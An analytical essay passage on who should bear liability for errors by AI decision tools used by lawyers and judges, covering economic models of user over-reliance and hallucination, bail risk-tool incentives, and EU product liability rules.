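Obidzinski and Oytana give two reasons why shifting some of the loss to the manufacturer can help, one of which is that a manufacturer that pays for real errors profits less from the user's mistaken belief. In the table, accuracy rises where it was too low and falls where it was too high. This can fail when the user undervalues improvements. Because a better tool makes the user think less, a liable manufacturer may make a poor tool even less accurate to keep the user thinking.

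The other reason is that the user may think harder. Bearing less of the loss gives the user less reason to think, but if the shift also makes the tool less accurate, there are more errors to guard against. In the last row, the second effect slightly outweighs the first, and effort rises from 9% to 10%. For the user who sees half of the errors, accuracy rises instead, and effort drops from 43% to 16%. Sharing the loss is still worthwhile, because the gain in accuracy is worth more than the lost effort.

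So evidence that users rely too much on a tool is not enough to justify making its manufacturer liable. Lawmakers would also need to know how users respond to improvements in the tool, and Obidzinski and Oytana accept that this will vary from tool to tool.

Correcting the user's belief would address the cause directly. A monopolist has no reason to do this, although a competitor might point out its rival's errors. A rule requiring that users be shown a verified error rate could therefore make sharing the loss unnecessary, if users believed the figure.

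### When nobody can see the accuracy

In Obidzinski and Oytana's model, the user misjudges the tool's accuracy but still notices when it improves. In *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026), the user can't observe the developer's investment at all. The paper studies AI that generates text and sometimes invents things, such as a legal precedent. The users are professionals, including lawyers and prosecutors.

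A lawyer, for example, has to choose between settling a case, which is safe, and taking it to trial. The AI's advice is correct if it is based on real information, and no better than a coin toss if it is based on a fabrication. The lawyer can spend time checking the advice, which catches some of the fabrications.

If the lawyer is liable, the lawyer checks exactly when checking is worth it for everyone. But the developer does nothing to improve the tool, because the lawyer won't pay for an improvement that nobody can see. If the developer is liable, it improves the tool, but the lawyer has less reason to check.

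De Chiara and colleagues' main result is that making the professional liable can be the better rule only if it gets the professional to check. Once the technology is reliable enough, making the developer liable is always better. In one of their numerical examples, a trial is worth 4 to the lawyer, and 30% of trials go badly, at a loss of 20 to the client and 4 to the lawyer's reputation. A check costs 0.2 and finds 80% of fabrications. The formulas give these results for two levels of existing technology, where "reliable" means free of fabrication:

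| Advice reliable without further investment | Who is liable | Reliability after investment | Does the lawyer check? | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Lawyer | 50% | Yes | 1.12 |
| 50% | Developer | 63% | No | 0.99 |
| 80% | Lawyer | 80% | Yes | 2.04 |
| 80% | Developer | 89% | No | 2.19 |

Which rule is better changes at about 65%, so a legislature that makes lawyers liable for using an unreliable tool may have to change the law as the tool improves.

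Developer liability can make professionals too cautious rather than reckless. A lawyer with a valuable reputation may foresee that they won't check the algorithm's advice, decide that relying on unchecked advice is too dangerous, and settle a case that should have gone to trial.

If the tool's accuracy is public, De Chiara and colleagues conclude that the user should bear the whole loss, as Obidzinski and Oytana do for well-informed users. The developer can then charge more for a more accurate tool, and the user still has a full incentive to check its recommendations. Much of the case for developer liability in this model therefore comes from the lack of a trustworthy accuracy figure.

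### Can a court penalize a lack of thought?

The rules discussed so far make someone pay whether or not they were careless. Under a negligence rule, people pay only if they took less care than the law requires. Obidzinski and Oytana point out that such a rule can't govern the effort a user puts into judgment, because nobody can observe how hard someone thought.

They also consider a negligence rule that would require the manufacturer to meet a minimum level of accuracy. A court might not know the right level, and finding out how much a manufacturer invested could be expensive. A minimum also doesn't help when users' mistaken beliefs have led the manufacturer to make the tool more accurate than the cost justifies.

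Records could make the user's effort partly visible. Neither Obidzinski and Oytana nor De Chiara and colleagues analyze how a partly reliable record would affect a user who trusts the tool too much, so this example is inferred from their models. Suppose a decision has an expected harm of 10, which a proper check would reduce to 6. The check costs the user 3, so it is worth doing. But this user believes that the tool makes half as many errors as it does, and so expects a harm of 5 without the check and 3 with it. Under full liability, the user skips the check, expecting to lose 5 without it and 3 + 3 = 6 with it.

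Suppose the user instead pays for all of the harm if the log records no check, and for none of it otherwise. Skipping the check still has an expected loss of 5, but checking now has a loss of only 3, so the user checks despite still trusting the tool too much. Splitting the loss could not achieve this, because it would reduce the user's share whether or not the user checked.

The weakness is that the user needs only evidence of a check, not the check itself. Suppose the user loses 0.5 by opening the file without reading it. If the log shows only that the user opened the file, this option carries the smallest loss. If the court detects a share *r* of these empty checks, the user expects to lose 0.5 + 5*r* by faking one, which is more than 3 only if *r* is above one half. The need to detect more than half of the fakes is a reason to log facts that only a reader of the file would know.

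De Chiara and colleagues find a similar problem with a rule that makes the developer liable only if the professional can prove having checked. In low-risk cases, the professional may check only to shift liability to the developer, and would go ahead whatever the check found. This is more likely when the check often misses fabrications, because finding one leaves the professional liable.

The outcome is worse if a court can confirm that the lawyer checked the advice but not what the lawyer found. With the same numbers as before, the lawyer would check whenever the advice was less than about 95% reliable. After discovering a fabrication, the lawyer would go to trial anyway and leave the developer to pay. If a court is going to use a log to decide who pays, the log therefore has to include the result of the check.

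### Judges do not pay damages

Judges are generally immune from damages claims over their decisions. In *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978), the US Supreme Court held that a judge was immune even though he had approved the sterilization of a 15-year-old girl without a hearing. Prosecutors in the United States are similarly protected for their work in court, so De Chiara and colleagues' results about liability fit private lawyers better than American prosecutors.

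For a judge, appeals, reputation and professional discipline have to take the place of damages. The closest case in De Chiara and colleagues' model has no liability. In that case, only concern for reputation and for the people harmed restrains the professional, and the developer has no reason to improve the tool. In the example above, such a professional follows every recommendation to take the risk without checking it.

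The argument for making a well-informed user pay for the harm doesn't apply to judges, because it depends on the user paying for both the harm and the tool, and a judge pays for neither. If the state compensates people for wrongful detention, the court administration that buys the tool has a reason to pay for accuracy, but the judge at the hearing still has no financial reason to check the recommendation.

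The argument for making the manufacturer pay carries over better from lawyers to judges. Its main drawback with lawyers is that reducing their liability gives them less reason to check the recommendation, but this doesn't apply to a judge who is already immune. The judge may still check less if the tool improves, or if the public starts to blame the vendor instead of the court.

Bail, however, raises a problem that neither model covers. Victims of released defendants can show that they were harmed, but detained defendants can seldom show that they would have behaved well. Suppose a vendor has to pay 3 for each wrongful release and 1 for each wrongful detention, the same losses as in the running example. If claimants could prove every error, the vendor would set its cut-off at 25%, the same as the judge's. If detained defendants can prove only one wrongful detention in ten, the vendor expects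 to pay 0.1 for each. Its best cut-off then falls to 0.1/(0.1 + 3), or about 3%, so it would recommend detention for almost everyone.

It would be safer to base the vendor's liability on mistakes that a court can verify regardless of what happens later. A fixed payment for each criminal record matched to the wrong person would give the vendor a reason to take care without encouraging it to favor detention. The payment should also apply to mistakes in the defendant's favor.

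### European liability law

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, the directive would have let courts request evidence from AI providers and presume causation under certain conditions. The Commission withdrew the proposal on 6 October 2025, after concluding that governments were unlikely to agree on it.

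The withdrawal is still controversial. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that a commissioner defended it in a parliamentary debate on 22 October 2026, saying that the AI Act and the revised Product Liability Directive cover some aspects of liability. Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, had objected in an interview that the Act's fines punish violations without compensating victims. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialists and Greens wanted new liability rules in the debate, while the center-right said that Europe needs less regulation.

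Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products* (2024), into national law. It covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. The 1985 directive continues to cover earlier products, so a risk tool that a court already uses will mostly stay under the old rules.

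The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault, and it counts software as a product. Its preamble adds that AI providers count as manufacturers but that information is not a product. A vendor might argue that a risk score is only information, although the software that calculates it is clearly covered.

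Several of the directive's rules deal with the difficulty of proof. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to comply. The manufacturer can try to rebut that presumption. A court must also presume a defect if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Once the AI Act's duties apply to court tools, a missing log or an inadequate technical file might help a claimant in this way.

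Claimants have three years to sue from the date they should have known about the damage, the defect and who is responsible, but the AI Act generally requires institutions to keep logs for only six months.

When a defective tool causes an injury that the directive covers, the vendor also can't reduce what it owes the victim by blaming someone else who contributed to the harm, such as an inattentive judge who failed to override the tool.

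But the directive covers only death, personal injury, damage to property and the loss of data. It counts medically recognized psychological harm as personal injury but doesn't cover loss of liberty, and its preamble excludes claims for purely economic loss or discrimination. Someone who spends two months in jail and loses a job because of another person's record would probably have no claim without a medical diagnosis. Someone injured by a wrongly released defendant has suffered a harm the directive covers, though they would still have to show that the tool was defective and caused the injury. The directive therefore gives vendors of bail tools more reason to avoid wrongful releases than wrongful detentions.

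National law can fill part of this gap because the directive leaves fault-based claims in place. *Enterprise Liability for Human-AI-Decisions* (Mayrhofer, 2025) examines the duty of care that organizations owe when their staff make decisions with AI, including steps to prevent over-reliance. Where national law allows such a claim against a court administration, a defendant could argue, without having to sue the judge, that the administration gave judges too little time to check the tool.
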